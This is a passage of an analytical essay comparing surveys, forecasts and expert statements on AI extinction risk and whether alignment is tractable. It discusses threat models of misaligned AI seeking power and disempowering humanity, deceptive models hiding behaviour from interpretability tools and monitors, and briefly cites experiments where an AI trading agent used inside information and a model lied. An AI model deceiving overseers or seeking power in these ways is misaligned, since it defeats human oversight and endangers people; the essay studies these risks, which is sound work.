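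Clarke and colleagues got much lower figures for the risk itself than Bensinger did, even though their definition was broader and included deliberate misuse of AI. Several differences between the surveys could explain this. About 19% of Bensinger's respondents who named an employer worked at MIRI, compared with 2% of Clarke and colleagues'. Bensinger let people write in any number, while Clarke and colleagues offered a menu with 14 options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers seem more normal. Because choices like these can change the median from 30% to 10%, comparing surveys is a poor way to find out whether worried people value safety work more.

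Respondents to the 2020 survey also estimated which kinds of catastrophe were most likely if AI caused one. The median respondent gave a total of 50% to the three scenarios in which misaligned AI systems take control of the future, and the rest to other scenarios, such as war or misuse. If that estimate is right, even a complete solution to alignment could leave about half of the risk.

### Is the research on track?

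Later surveys asked more directly about the state of the research. In 2024 AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers. It recruited them almost entirely through posts on the forum LessWrong. These researchers generally didn't think current work was on track to solve alignment before AGI, and they doubted that the existing research programmes covered the plausible approaches well (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024, *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*).

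This measures whether current research is effective enough to meet a deadline, the arrival of AGI. A researcher who came to expect AGI ten years sooner would have to say the field was less on track, even if she thought as highly of the research as before. In 2024 most respondents didn't expect AGI within five years. Many have probably changed their minds since, so their answers reflect opinion before the recent jump in what AI can do.

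The researchers' doubts about current work didn't extend to all alignment work. AE Studio's other write-up, *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, describes them as more hopeful about making significant progress before AGI than they had predicted their colleagues would be. Someone can expect significant progress and still think it will fall short of a solution. More than 60% also supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development, which makes sense for people who think the research is promising but behind schedule.

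Bensinger's results show a similar misjudgement of colleagues. In 2017 he predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would give more than a 10% chance to a drastic loss caused by unsolved technical problems. In his survey, 58% of the technical and strategy researchers from those organisations gave more than 10% to a similar question, Q1, though that group had only 19 people. In both cases insiders seem to have overestimated the field's pessimism, which is a reason to prefer even a mediocre survey to one person's impression of what safety researchers believe.

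People disagree about how mediocre this survey was. One person who quit halfway through complained that it was long and expected most respondents to be junior people with time to spare. AE Studio replied that about 80% of respondents had funding for their work and about 75% had been doing it for more than a year. It added that the survey took about 15 minutes and that completing it earned a $40 donation to charity. Neither argument shows how the people who didn't respond would have answered.

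AE Studio didn't report a question about the probability of catastrophe, so its results can't show whether beliefs about risk and alignment are correlated. It did ask about personality, and found that the leaders of alignment organisations were unusually optimistic in general. Personality and moral values together predicted researchers' positions on alignment questions better than chance. If another survey does find a correlation, temperament could explain it. A cheerful person might be both less afraid of AI and more confident in safety research, even if neither belief influenced the other.

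### The polls and grades of 2026

More recent evidence on efficacy is more limited. Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a group that wants AI systems to care about all sentient beings, ran two sets of polls on the Effective Altruism Forum in summer 2026. The first set, reported in *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward, 2026), collected reactions to statements about alignment, including some about animals and digital minds.

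The comments are more informative than the votes would be. Dawn Drescher observed that some people use "alignment" for an AI that acts roughly as a well-intentioned person would, while others mean something much more sophisticated and "very very hard". Two people could therefore agree on every fact about AI and still disagree about how hard alignment is. Drescher also wasn't sure whether the danger of research backfiring should count against its tractability or against the size of the problem. Miles Tidmarsh replied that CaML would count it as low tractability. In most surveys, respondents have to settle such questions themselves.

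In the second set, forum readers voted on 15 statements, and a panel of 14 researchers responded to 14 of them. CaML's *What is the alignment community thinking* reports that 84% of forum voters agreed that deceptive AIs will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from mechanistic interpretability tools, which researchers use to examine a model's internal workings. The panel was much more divided. One member thought the tools would still work with reasonable precautions, and another expected an arms race. Only three of 73 forum voters thought that work on "s-risks", the risks of suffering on an enormous scale, was on track.

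Both results concern how well the methods work now or will work in the near future, since voters were supposed to think about the next two years unless a statement said otherwise. They cover one family of methods and one unusual branch of the field, so they don't show what the panel thinks of alignment research as a whole. CaML reported no risk estimates to compare them with. The panel isn't typical either. Howie Lempel pointed out that about five of its 14 members work mainly on animal welfare or digital sentience, and CaML agreed that it should make this clearer.

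Another kind of judgement comes from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, asked seven outside experts to grade nine AI companies on 37 indicators. Their grades for "existential safety" in the July edition were:

| Company | Grade |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | D+ |
| OpenAI | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | D |
| Meta, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral | F |

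It was the industry's weakest area of the six. Panellists called the companies' constructive attempts "entirely inadequate" and questioned the field's reliance on interpretability and on monitoring models' written reasoning because "detection is not prevention".

The grades come closest to measuring current efficacy, but they assess how companies behave. An F would suggest that alignment is difficult if the company had tried hard and failed, but it is no evidence either way if the company hasn't tried. Several of the Fs seem to have gone to companies that haven't tried. The reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and they criticised Mistral's leaders for playing down the risk instead of explaining how they would control it. A reviewer could give those grades and think the remaining risk highly tractable, because the companies have left so much undone.

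Disclosure affects the grades too. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), four of the nine companies didn't answer the Future of Life Institute's questionnaire, and all four are among those with an F for existential safety. The panel includes people well known for their concern about AI, such as Stuart Russell and David Krueger, who initiated a widely publicised statement on AI risk in 2023. Outsiders can't check whether the most worried reviewers gave the lowest grades, because the institute keeps individual grades confidential and doesn't publish the reviewers' own estimates of risk.

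### Where the field's leaders want more effort

The most direct recent evidence on what people who work on AI safety think of *additional* work comes from the Summit on Existential Security, a small gathering for leaders in the field. In February 2026 the organisers surveyed the people due to attend, and they published the results for the 59 who agreed to share their answers.

The median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Half of the answers were between 14% and 50%. These figures aren't quite P(doom) estimates, because the question didn't mention AI and one respondent was thinking mostly of other causes, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Some respondents also counted disempowerment only if human values disappeared along with human control.

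The survey reported only one correlation with risk estimates, which was with timelines and has no direct bearing on tractability. People who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher estimates of the risk (*r* = −0.25 between the expected year and the risk). That correlation accounts for about 6% of the variation and, with 59 people, falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

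Respondents also chose up to three areas that most needed significantly more resources. The most popular were advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States. Only 15% chose technical AI safety research, which came tenth out of 14. In a separate question about types of risk, respondents leaned very slightly towards giving fewer resources to the danger of misaligned AI taking over, with an average of −0.14 on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more).

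This doesn't necessarily mean that a group that puts the risk at 25% has little faith in alignment research, because priorities depend on how much others already spend as well as on what the work achieves. Someone might think technical research very productive but leave it out because AI companies now pay for a lot of it, while hardly anybody pays for work on relations with China. Attendees also broadly agreed that the field was shorter of talented people than of money, which would lower the value of extra funding even for research they admired.

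A commenter pointed out another flaw in the question about types of risk. The question asked whether the community should direct more or less resources to each risk "on the current margin". Some respondents may have thought they could answer "more" for every risk. Others may have assumed a fixed budget, so that more for one risk meant less for another. Under the second reading, a negative score for misaligned AI might mean only that it already gets the largest share.

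The same commenter objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a particular cluster of ideas, given them memos by some of the most central figures in that cluster, and then polled them. The danger of people using AI to seize power was a theme of several popular memos, and it ranked first in the survey, with 43 of the 59 respondents wanting more resources for it. The organisers accepted that there was probably some effect but thought it was small, because many people seem to have answered before reading the memos and would have had opinions on these questions anyway.

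The results suggest, but do not show, that people who see more risk want more resources for alignment. Respondents who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more resources for the danger of misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned clearly towards fewer. People with shorter timelines also tended to give higher risks.

Weak correlations with the expected date of AGI don't show whether people who rate the risk higher also support more alignment resources. Even if the correlation between a later date and support for more resources were −0.5, which would be fairly strong, the −0.25 correlation between date and risk would allow the correlation between risk and support to be anything from about −0.71 to +0.96. The organisers could settle the question by comparing each person's risk estimate with their answer on misaligned AI, but their published results don't include that comparison.

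## Forecasts that break the risk into steps

Two people who both put the risk from AI at 25% might have different reasons. One might expect alignment research to fail, while the other expects it to succeed but thinks companies will ignore the results. A forecast that gives each step towards catastrophe its own probability can show this difference. An attitude survey usually can't, because agreeing that alignment is hard doesn't show how much of someone's risk estimate depends on that difficulty.

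### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) makes a much-discussed forecast of this kind. Carlsmith wrote it while working at Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research. The forecast concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks such as science or military strategy, make plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people. Each probability below assumes all earlier premises are true.

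| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | What it mainly concerns |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Such systems are possible and affordable | 65% | Timing |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | Incentives |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | Alignment difficulty |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Deployment, and correction of early failures |
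| 5. This grows until almost all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | Correction after a serious failure |
| 6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | The value of what is lost |

The product is the estimated risk:

$$0.65 \times 0.80 \times 0.40 \times 0.65 \times 0.40 \times 0.95 \approx 0.051$$

Carlsmith gets this 5% by multiplying the probability of premise 3, that alignment is difficult, by the probabilities of his other premises. If he had been certain of premise 3, the total would have been 12.8%, and if he had given it 20%, the total would have been 2.6%. Among people who agreed with him on every other premise, estimates of alignment difficulty and total risk would therefore be perfectly correlated.

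But they may disagree about whether people will correct AI failures. Carlsmith gives premise 4 a 35% chance of being false, partly because he expects smaller accidents to come first and people to respond to them. Premise 5 is about whether people could still regain control after damage on the scale of six Hurricane Katrinas. Someone who expects them to regain control can think alignment is very hard and still put the risk low.

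A person's overall risk estimate can also rise without any change in their view of alignment. Someone who now regards premises 1 and 2 as certain, and keeps Carlsmith's probabilities for the other four, gets a total of 9.9%. Carlsmith raised his own total to more than 10% in May 2022, but the new total alone isn't enough to tell which premises he changed. He had never been very confident in the original figure, and his low and high guesses for the premises gave totals from about 1% to 40%.

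None of the premises specifies an amount of safety work. Carlsmith allows for the responses he expects from companies and governments, so his total is the risk that remains after them. He sets aside the question of which interventions could lower it.

### Do people who find alignment hard also expect correction to fail?

Open Philanthropy asked a range of people to review the report, and *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* links to their probabilities. Ten of the 12 reviewers in the public table gave a number for alignment difficulty as Carlsmith had defined it:

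| Reviewer | Alignment difficulty (3) | High-impact failures (4) | Disempowerment (5) | Overall risk by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous software engineer | 80% | 10% | 90% | 2% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 75% | 90% | 95% | 65% |
| Eli Lifland | 75% | 90% | 80% | 30% |
| Neel Nanda | 70% | 63% | 64% | 9% |
| Ben Levinstein | 65% | 80% | 50% | 12% |
| Christian Tarsney | 50% | 40% | 50% | 3.5% |
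| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 40% | 65% | 20% | 0.5% |
| David Wallace | 30% | 95% | 75% | 2% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 15% | 50% | 30% | 0.4% |
| David Thorstad | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 0.00002% |

About a year later, Good Judgment, a forecasting company, put the same questions to 21 "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate records on shorter-term questions. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith, 2023) also includes their individual answers, and 20 of them gave a number for alignment difficulty.

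The next table gives rank correlations, calculated afresh from these answers. A rank correlation compares the order in which two questions place people, so Thorstad's tiny numbers count only as the lowest in the group. (Wallace gave no figure for premise 6, and the calculation treats it as 100%.)

| Alignment difficulty compared with | 10 reviewers | 20 superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| High-impact failures | 0.10 | −0.30 |
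| Disempowerment | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| The other five premises multiplied together | 0.68 | 0.03 |

Reviewers who thought alignment was harder also tended to think people would not recover from a serious failure. This helps explain why their overall risk estimates are so far apart. Excluding Thorstad, their answers on difficulty differ by a factor of about five, and their overall risk estimates by a factor of about 160.

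The sample is only ten people, and Open Philanthropy didn't choose them at random. The true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.95, although the measured 0.83 falls only to 0.77 without Thorstad. The table leaves out Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who merged several premises. Including him would have strengthened the pattern, since he gave 95% to something like premise 3 and 95% to catastrophe following from it.

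The superforecasters don't show the same pattern. One was certain that alignment would be much harder, but gave a 0.001% chance that the resulting systems would cause $1 trillion of damage. With 20 superforecasters, the true correlation between their estimates of alignment difficulty and disempowerment could be anything from about −0.2 to +0.6, so it isn't clear that they differ from the reviewers.

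As a group, though, the forecasters thought alignment was harder than Carlsmith did, and they thought the risk was lower. By May 2023, after discussion, their median for premise 3 was 58%, compared with his 40%. They gave 25% for high-impact failures, compared with his 65%, and 5% for disempowerment, compared with his 40%. Their overall estimate was 1%, compared with his 5%. They also gave only 40% to the claim that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith regards that as largely an ethical question, so he sees little reason to defer to forecasters on it.

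These forecasters expect later safeguards to work almost always, so their answers imply that even a complete solution to alignment would remove at most about one percentage point of risk by 2070. An attitude survey would class them as pessimists about how hard alignment is but sceptics about how severe the risk is.

### What multiplication can hide

Multiplying the premises' probabilities is valid only if each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true, which is hard to do. Suppose there are two equally likely kinds of world. In one, alignment and correction each have a 90% chance of failing, and in the other, each has a 10% chance. Without knowing which world we are in, we would give each a 50% chance of failing, and multiplying those gives 25%. But if the two failures are independent within each kind of world, the chance of both is 41%, because alignment failing makes it more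 likely that we are in the world where correction usually fails too.

The correct answer is 41%, because failures tend to come together:

$$0.5 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.41$$

If we learn that alignment has failed, we are probably in the harder world, so the chance that correction also fails should rise from 50% to 82%. Multiplying the two unconditional probabilities therefore understates the chance that both fail by 16 points, which is the covariance of the two failures. This covariance also matters when combining risk with tractability.

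Yudkowsky calls such errors the multiple-stage fallacy. Another cause is reluctance to give any premise a very high probability. A commenter on the reviews pointed out that if someone refuses to go above 99%, adding ten practically certain conditions will lower their overall estimate by about a tenth.

The reviewers' answers suggest that this problem is real. Garfinkel's probabilities for the premises multiply to 0.4%, but he was surprised it was so low and would have predicted closer to a couple of per cent. Kokotajlo's multiply to 44%, while his overall estimate was 65%. One superforecaster's multiply to 0.4%, while their overall estimate was 15%. They may have misread a question or changed their mind between questions, but the step-by-step estimate could also have missed dependence between the steps.

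Carlsmith knew that splitting an argument into many premises can make the final probability too low. He reworked the argument with only three premises and again got about 5%, though he admitted that he was by then used to thinking in terms of six. He also points out that a single overall guess can hide how many things must go wrong. He treats the product of his premises' probabilities as a lower bound, because AI could cause a catastrophe even if some of the premises are false.

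The correlation of 0.83 means that people who are pessimistic about one step tend to be pessimistic about another. This can happen even if everyone correctly conditions each estimate on the earlier steps, so the correlation is not itself evidence of the fallacy. The individual premises probably show where these people disagree better than the totals do.

### Four ways to survive

The anonymous engineer and Wallace both put the overall risk at 2%. The engineer thought alignment would probably be very hard, but expected early accidents to prompt enough correction to prevent a high-impact failure. Wallace thought alignment would probably not be so hard, and gave only a 10% chance that the relevant systems would be possible by 2070.

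Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, offer a way to sort such people by asking what would save humanity. They consider four possibilities:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals don't lead it to destroy humanity.
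- **Oversight:** some systems do have dangerous goals, but people reliably detect and disable them.

These work like successive layers of protection, and P(doom) is the probability that all four fail. Each layer's chance of success is conditional on the previous ones having failed. If each chance is 50%, P(doom) is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. If each is 10%, P(doom) is 0.9⁴, or about 66%.

In the table below, Ana has the four numbers that Cappelen and colleagues give to an "alignment fan". Ben is an invented opponent with the same numbers in a different order.

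| Chance that this saves humanity, if the layers above it fail | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 10% | 50% |
| Cultural plateau | 20% | 40% |
| Alignment | 50% | 20% |
| Oversight | 40% | 10% |
| **P(doom)** | **21.6%** | **21.6%** |

Suppose both think that a research programme would raise alignment's chance of success by 10 percentage points. Ana's P(doom) would fall by 4.3 points and Ben's by only 2.7, mainly because Ben thinks a plateau will probably make alignment unnecessary. They may also disagree about how much the programme would help, since Ben could give alignment a 20% chance either because he thinks the problem is nearly impossible or because he thinks it is neglected. Cappelen and colleagues recognise that the best strategy depends on how likely each story is and how far people can change that likelihood.

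Two people with the same P(doom) can even disagree about whether a piece of safety work does good or harm. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a safety technology that stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Because there is no disaster, nobody bans further development, and in 2040 a more powerful system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. Someone who expects a ban to save us might therefore prefer work that turns accidents into political action over work that prevents them. (Cappelen and colleagues don't conclude that people should let accidents happen, since preventing one may hardly affect the chance of a ban and avoids the immediate harm.)

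A critic could object that this model makes survival look too easy, because any one of the four layers is enough. Soares argued in his review that survival should be treated as needing several things to go right at once. But Cappelen and colleagues consider a period of thousands of years, over which small risks accumulate. Oversight with a 0.1% chance of failing each year would have about a 63% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 years. Because they consider such a long period, their P(doom) figures aren't comparable with Carlsmith's, which stop at 2070.

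### Forecasters who argued with each other

Superforecasters and AI experts still disagreed about AI risk after months of discussion in a forecasting tournament, which suggests that the disagreement did not come mostly from people not having heard the best arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* introduced the results of the tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 and brought superforecasters together with experts on various threats to humanity. Participants exchanged reasons, revised their forecasts and could win prizes for good explanations. At the end, the median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at 3%.

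People dispute how much this shows about argument. One participant, commenting on Carlsmith's post about the superforecasters, recalled that "barely any arguing happened", at least in their own subgroup. The main AI questions specified a date and a number of deaths but no level of safety effort, so the answers can't show whether the experts thought the extra risk could be avoided.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (2024) describes a much more intensive discussion that the institute then arranged. The institute recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks in 2023, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned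 group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said their changes weren't due to arguments made during the project.

The two sides could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding is not a good explanation. Nor did they disagree about whether powerful AI was coming. Both medians were close to 90% for AI that beats humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental tasks by 2100. They differed more about four other things:

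- how long AI would take to become far more capable than humans in every relevant area
- how often AI systems would develop goals that might lead to extinction
- whether killing everyone would remain difficult even for advanced AI
- how well society would respond to the danger

The second item resembles Carlsmith's difficulty premise, and the last resembles his premises about correction. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Their forecasts for the next 1,000 years were much closer. The concerned group gave a 40% chance to at least one of several very bad outcomes, which included extinction and large falls in population or wellbeing, and the sceptics gave 30%.

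The most useful part for judging whether alignment can be solved is the search for "cruxes", events by 2030 expected to change a group's risk estimate the most. The concerned group's best cruxes tended to involve alignment and alignment research, while the sceptics' tended to involve lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power harmfully. This suggests that many concerned participants thought the outcome depended on how alignment went and hadn't already ruled out success, and that the sceptics wanted evidence that the danger existed.

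These forecasts were conditional on events, including some related to safety research, but not on the amount of effort put into that research. Good news about alignment could lower someone's P(doom) even if they thought extra researchers would not make such news more likely. Even one of the best cruxes would close only about 5% of the gap between the groups. Because the institute chose the 22 participants for their opposing views on risk, their forecasts can't show how strongly views on severity and difficulty are correlated among experts in general.

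### What the expert panel was asked

The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which has surveyed more than 300 experts repeatedly since 2025. Its first three waves covered AI progress, science and social impact, but not catastrophic risk. A reader of the early results suggested asking for risk forecasts conditional on particular interventions. The institute asked the panel about catastrophic risk in May and June 2026, but made the forecasts conditional on the speed of AI progress instead.

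The Forecasting Research Institute defined an AI catastrophe as one that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert gave these probabilities:

| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant, while in the rapid scenario it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

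Progress could be slow because the science is hard, because investors lose interest, or because governments agree on limits, and the risk could be different in each case. The 8-point gap in the last column therefore does not necessarily show the benefit of slowing AI down. In their written reasons, the experts broadly agreed that faster progress leaves less time for policy and society to adapt, but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective rules before a catastrophe on this scale.

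In the same wave, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The institute asked when such a restriction would happen, but not how much lower the risk of catastrophe would be if it did.

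## What prominent experts have said about both questions

In essays and interviews, well-known researchers often discuss both how severe the risk is and how likely alignment is to be solved, and they usually give reasons. Their statements are harder to compare than survey answers, but they show how one person can fit the two beliefs together.

### Fifteen people and a rule for sorting them

The table sorts 15 people into the four combinations described earlier. Severity counts as high if a person gives at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similar catastrophe. For people who give no number, it counts as high if they say they expect catastrophe or that the risk is far greater than society should accept.

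Experts who rate the risk high are listed under "tractable" if they think technical safety work could remove much of it, perhaps with help from regulation or slower development. They are listed under "futile" if they think research can't prevent a catastrophe while development continues. Experts who rate the risk low are grouped by the reason they give. Statements from 2025 and 2026 take priority, but some experts' clearest statements are older.

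| Person | Severity | Alignment and current methods | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares | August 2025: extinction is the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's methods | August 2025: it would very probably pursue the wrong goals, but aggressive policy could avert catastrophe | High and futile |
| Roman Yampolskiy | 2024: catastrophe is almost certain | 2024: people can't control a superintelligence | High and futile |
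| Geoffrey Hinton | April 2024: more than 50% | August 2025: keeping smarter AI submissive will fail, but making it care about people might work | High and tractable |
| Yoshua Bengio | July 2023: about 20% | January 2026: people can build AI that has no hidden goals | High and tractable |
| Stuart Russell | December 2025: AI needs to become millions of times safer | December 2025: safe AI is possible, but won't happen without regulation | High and tractable |
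| Ryan Greenblatt | 2025: 7% to 75%, depending on effort | Early 2026: oversight methods have worked better than expected, but much will break down with very superhuman models | High and tractable |
| Jan Leike | 2023: between 10% and 90% | 2026: alignment isn't solved, but increasingly looks solvable | High and tractable |
| Evan Hubinger | September 2026: more than 10% within a decade | Early 2026: the crucial problem is overseeing AI smarter than people, and nobody has yet seen how today's methods will cope | High and tractable |
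| Dario Amodei | 2025: 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" | September 2026: capabilities must advance more slowly so that risk prevention can keep up | High and tractable |
| David Dalrymple | July 2026: less than 5% | July 2026: alignment is on track | Low because easily solved |
| Adrià Garriga-Alonso | Late 2025: no figure, but the classic story of losing control doesn't match the evidence | Late 2025: present tools will probably be enough | Low because easily solved |
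| Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope | November 2023: about 1% | November 2023: AI is easier to control than people are | Low because easily solved |
| Yann LeCun | October 2024: the idea that AI threatens humanity is nonsense | August 2025: designers can build in obedience and empathy | Low, for both reasons |

Yudkowsky, Soares and Yampolskiy all think people could avoid the catastrophe by not building superintelligence (AI that far surpasses humans at everything). The rule for tractability counts research but not policy. If it also counted an enforced halt, nobody in the table would be in the futile group.

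The 10% threshold matters less. Lowering it to 5% would not change which group anyone is in, while raising it to 25% would put Bengio, and perhaps Hubinger, with the people who think the danger is small, though neither thinks so.

### Why some conclude that development must stop

In *The Problem*, Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that AI progress won't stop at the human level (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025). In the board game Go, for example, AI went within a year from never having won a match against a professional to never losing one, even to the best. They expect superintelligence to pursue goals, very probably the wrong ones, and they think a system with the wrong goals and far more ability than people would be lethal.

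Their conclusion depends on how soon powerful AI arrives as well as how hard alignment is. In 2025 they were unwilling to rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would have been moderately surprised if it took another two decades. If alignment takes longer than that, speeding up research may not be enough, but a halt would give researchers the extra time they need. They also doubt that anyone could learn from a failed attempt, since the first serious failure might leave nobody alive to try again.

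Yudkowsky and Soares's forecast is about superintelligence built with methods like the current ones, so it allows that alignment could be solved one day. Yampolskiy goes further, arguing in *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* (2024) that people can't fully understand, predict or control something more intelligent than they are, which would make a permanent solution impossible. Both views support a halt, but only Yudkowsky and Soares have reason to hope that researchers could use the time to solve the problem. Even at his most pessimistic, Yudkowsky has urged people to keep working and to judge their work by how much it improves the log-odds of survival.

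In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo said he expected AI takeover and human extinction by default, a forecast similar to Yudkowsky's. But he gave humanity a 25–30% chance of a much better future, which would need countries to coordinate and use hardware checks to enforce their agreements.

### Why others call the problem serious but workable

Researchers at AI companies mostly reject the idea that alignment must succeed on the first try. Leike told Transformer that developers can improve their safeguards step by step as the models improve. They release many models, each somewhat stronger than the last, so they can find a fault in one and correct it in the next. They can also use a weaker, trusted model to monitor a stronger one.

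Researchers practise on small cases of misalignment that they create deliberately. They call these cases "model organisms," after the fruit flies that biologists study. Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, values them because researchers can use them to test whether a remedy works.

But Leike says alignment is still "on easy mode" because today's models aren't really superhuman. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects trouble to be especially likely once AI systems become more powerful than people, because they will then have many more ways to act, including by deceiving people. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, by Boaz Barak of OpenAI, adds that making even today's models withstand deliberate attempts to make them misbehave remains an unsolved problem.

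So the disagreement with Yudkowsky is partly about whether we can infer much about later models from success with current ones. The record so far supports the companies' premise that progress comes in many steps. It gives less support to their hope that the method will keep working, because the method depends on people noticing mistakes, and a more capable system might hide them.

Russell is also optimistic about the technical problem. He thinks safe AI is possible, but that companies won't make it as safe as people expect nuclear reactors to be unless regulation forces them to.

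Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, thinks much of the danger comes from building AI systems that pursue goals of their own. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues proposed an alternative called "Scientist AI", which would explain the world and estimate how likely statements are to be true but wouldn't pursue any goals. It could also act as a guardrail for another AI system by estimating the probability that a proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if that probability were too high.

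This explains how Bengio can be seriously concerned and still pursue a research programme. If the danger comes from a design choice, engineers can choose differently. In 2025 he founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop the idea, and in January 2026 he told Fortune that the work had made him much more optimistic. The programme still needs a working system that is useful enough to compete with ordinary AI agents, and companies would have to adopt it. Bengio is confident that such a system is possible, but that doesn't mean he expects companies to adopt it.

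Hinton's view is harder to classify. At a conference in August 2025, he said that keeping AI submissive wouldn't work once it was much smarter than people, and suggested giving it something like a mother's instinct to care for her child. He admitted that he didn't know how to do this. The table lists him under "tractable" because he thinks there is something worth trying, but he has much less of a plan than Bengio.

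### Why some expect control to be easy

Belrose and Pope, both machine-learning researchers, argue in *AI is easy to control* (2023) that developers have far more influence over an AI system than parents or governments have over a person. Developers can inspect and change every number inside the system, test it in thousands of invented situations, and use training to alter whatever produced a bad answer. Belrose and Pope also think that human values are fairly simple and appear throughout the training data, so a model should learn them early, before it is capable of sophisticated deception. They put the risk of an AI takeover at about 1%, which they consider worth attention but not the world's main danger.

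This argument has a gap, because people can read every number in a neural network without understanding it. But the claim about values has held up quite well. According to Transformer, Bengio, Russell and LeCun were still debating in 2019 whether AI could ever come to understand human values. Models have since gained a good grasp of them from training on vast amounts of human writing. This solves only part of the problem, because a system can understand what people value without being motivated by it.

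Garriga-Alonso relies more on experiments in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* In one, an AI trading agent could trade on inside information. Instructions that strongly discouraged this cut misbehaviour to nearly zero, which suggests to him that the model had been trying to do what its managers seemed to want. In another, researchers trained a model against a lie detector that read its internal activity, and the model's rate of lying fell from 25% to 5%.

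Garriga-Alonso anticipates the objection that current models behave well only because they are too weak to take over. He replies that they are also too weak to hide a takeover plot from people reading their written reasoning, where nobody has seen one. This is reasonable evidence about current models, but it weakens as models get better at hiding things. He says he isn't fully convinced and wants researchers to keep doing "all the obvious things" for alignment and to watch for warning signs.

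LeCun gives two reasons for his low estimate of AI risk. He thinks today's language models are a poor route to human-level intelligence, so he sees little danger in them. He also thinks designers of more capable systems can build in fixed objectives, such as obeying people and having empathy for them, much as evolution gave animals instincts. Field's survey found that beliefs like these were correlated. Belrose and Pope are much more impressed than LeCun by what current training methods can do.

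### Dalrymple changed his mind twice

Dalrymple's reported fall from 40–50% to 5–8% is the best-documented recent change of mind, but it returned him to something like his original view. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, a podcast interview from July 2026, he recalled reading a book by the futurist Ray Kurzweil at age eight and concluding that superintelligent machines would also be wise. In about 2012 he was still saying online that AI risk didn't worry him.

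AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system, helped change that. Its predecessor had learned from human games, but AlphaGo Zero surpassed it without studying any. Dalrymple took this to mean that an AI could acquire dangerous abilities without learning any human values. He later started a British government programme that treats powerful AI "kind of like uranium", to be kept in a secure container and used only to produce things that people can check.

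In 2025 he moved back towards his earlier view because of new language models. In *Dialogue*, where he uses his online name, Davidad, he says that the most efficient way to develop strategic ability turns out to involve learning nearly all human concepts, including what it means to be good. He now thinks this makes alignment far easier than he had believed. Both times he changed his view, his estimate of the danger rose or fell with his estimate of how hard alignment is, as one would expect if the first depends on the second.

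He confirms the 5–8% himself in *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism*, a January 2026 dialogue by Vals and davidad, where he calls that level of risk "unacceptable and worthy of more effort to reduce". The earlier 40–50%, and the condition that alignment makes no further progress, come from Transformer, not the dialogue. The introduction to the July podcast, which an AI model wrote, gives another starting point, between 70% and 80% in 2022. It is therefore more certain that his estimate fell than how far it fell.

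It is also unclear whether Dalrymple's 5–8% estimate assumes further progress on alignment. If it assumes none, it is close to a no-effort risk, and his residual risk would be lower. If it includes the progress he expects, it is already a residual risk.

By July his estimate was below 5%, and he divided it into five dangers of about one percentage point each:

- he is wrong that advanced AI tends to become wise
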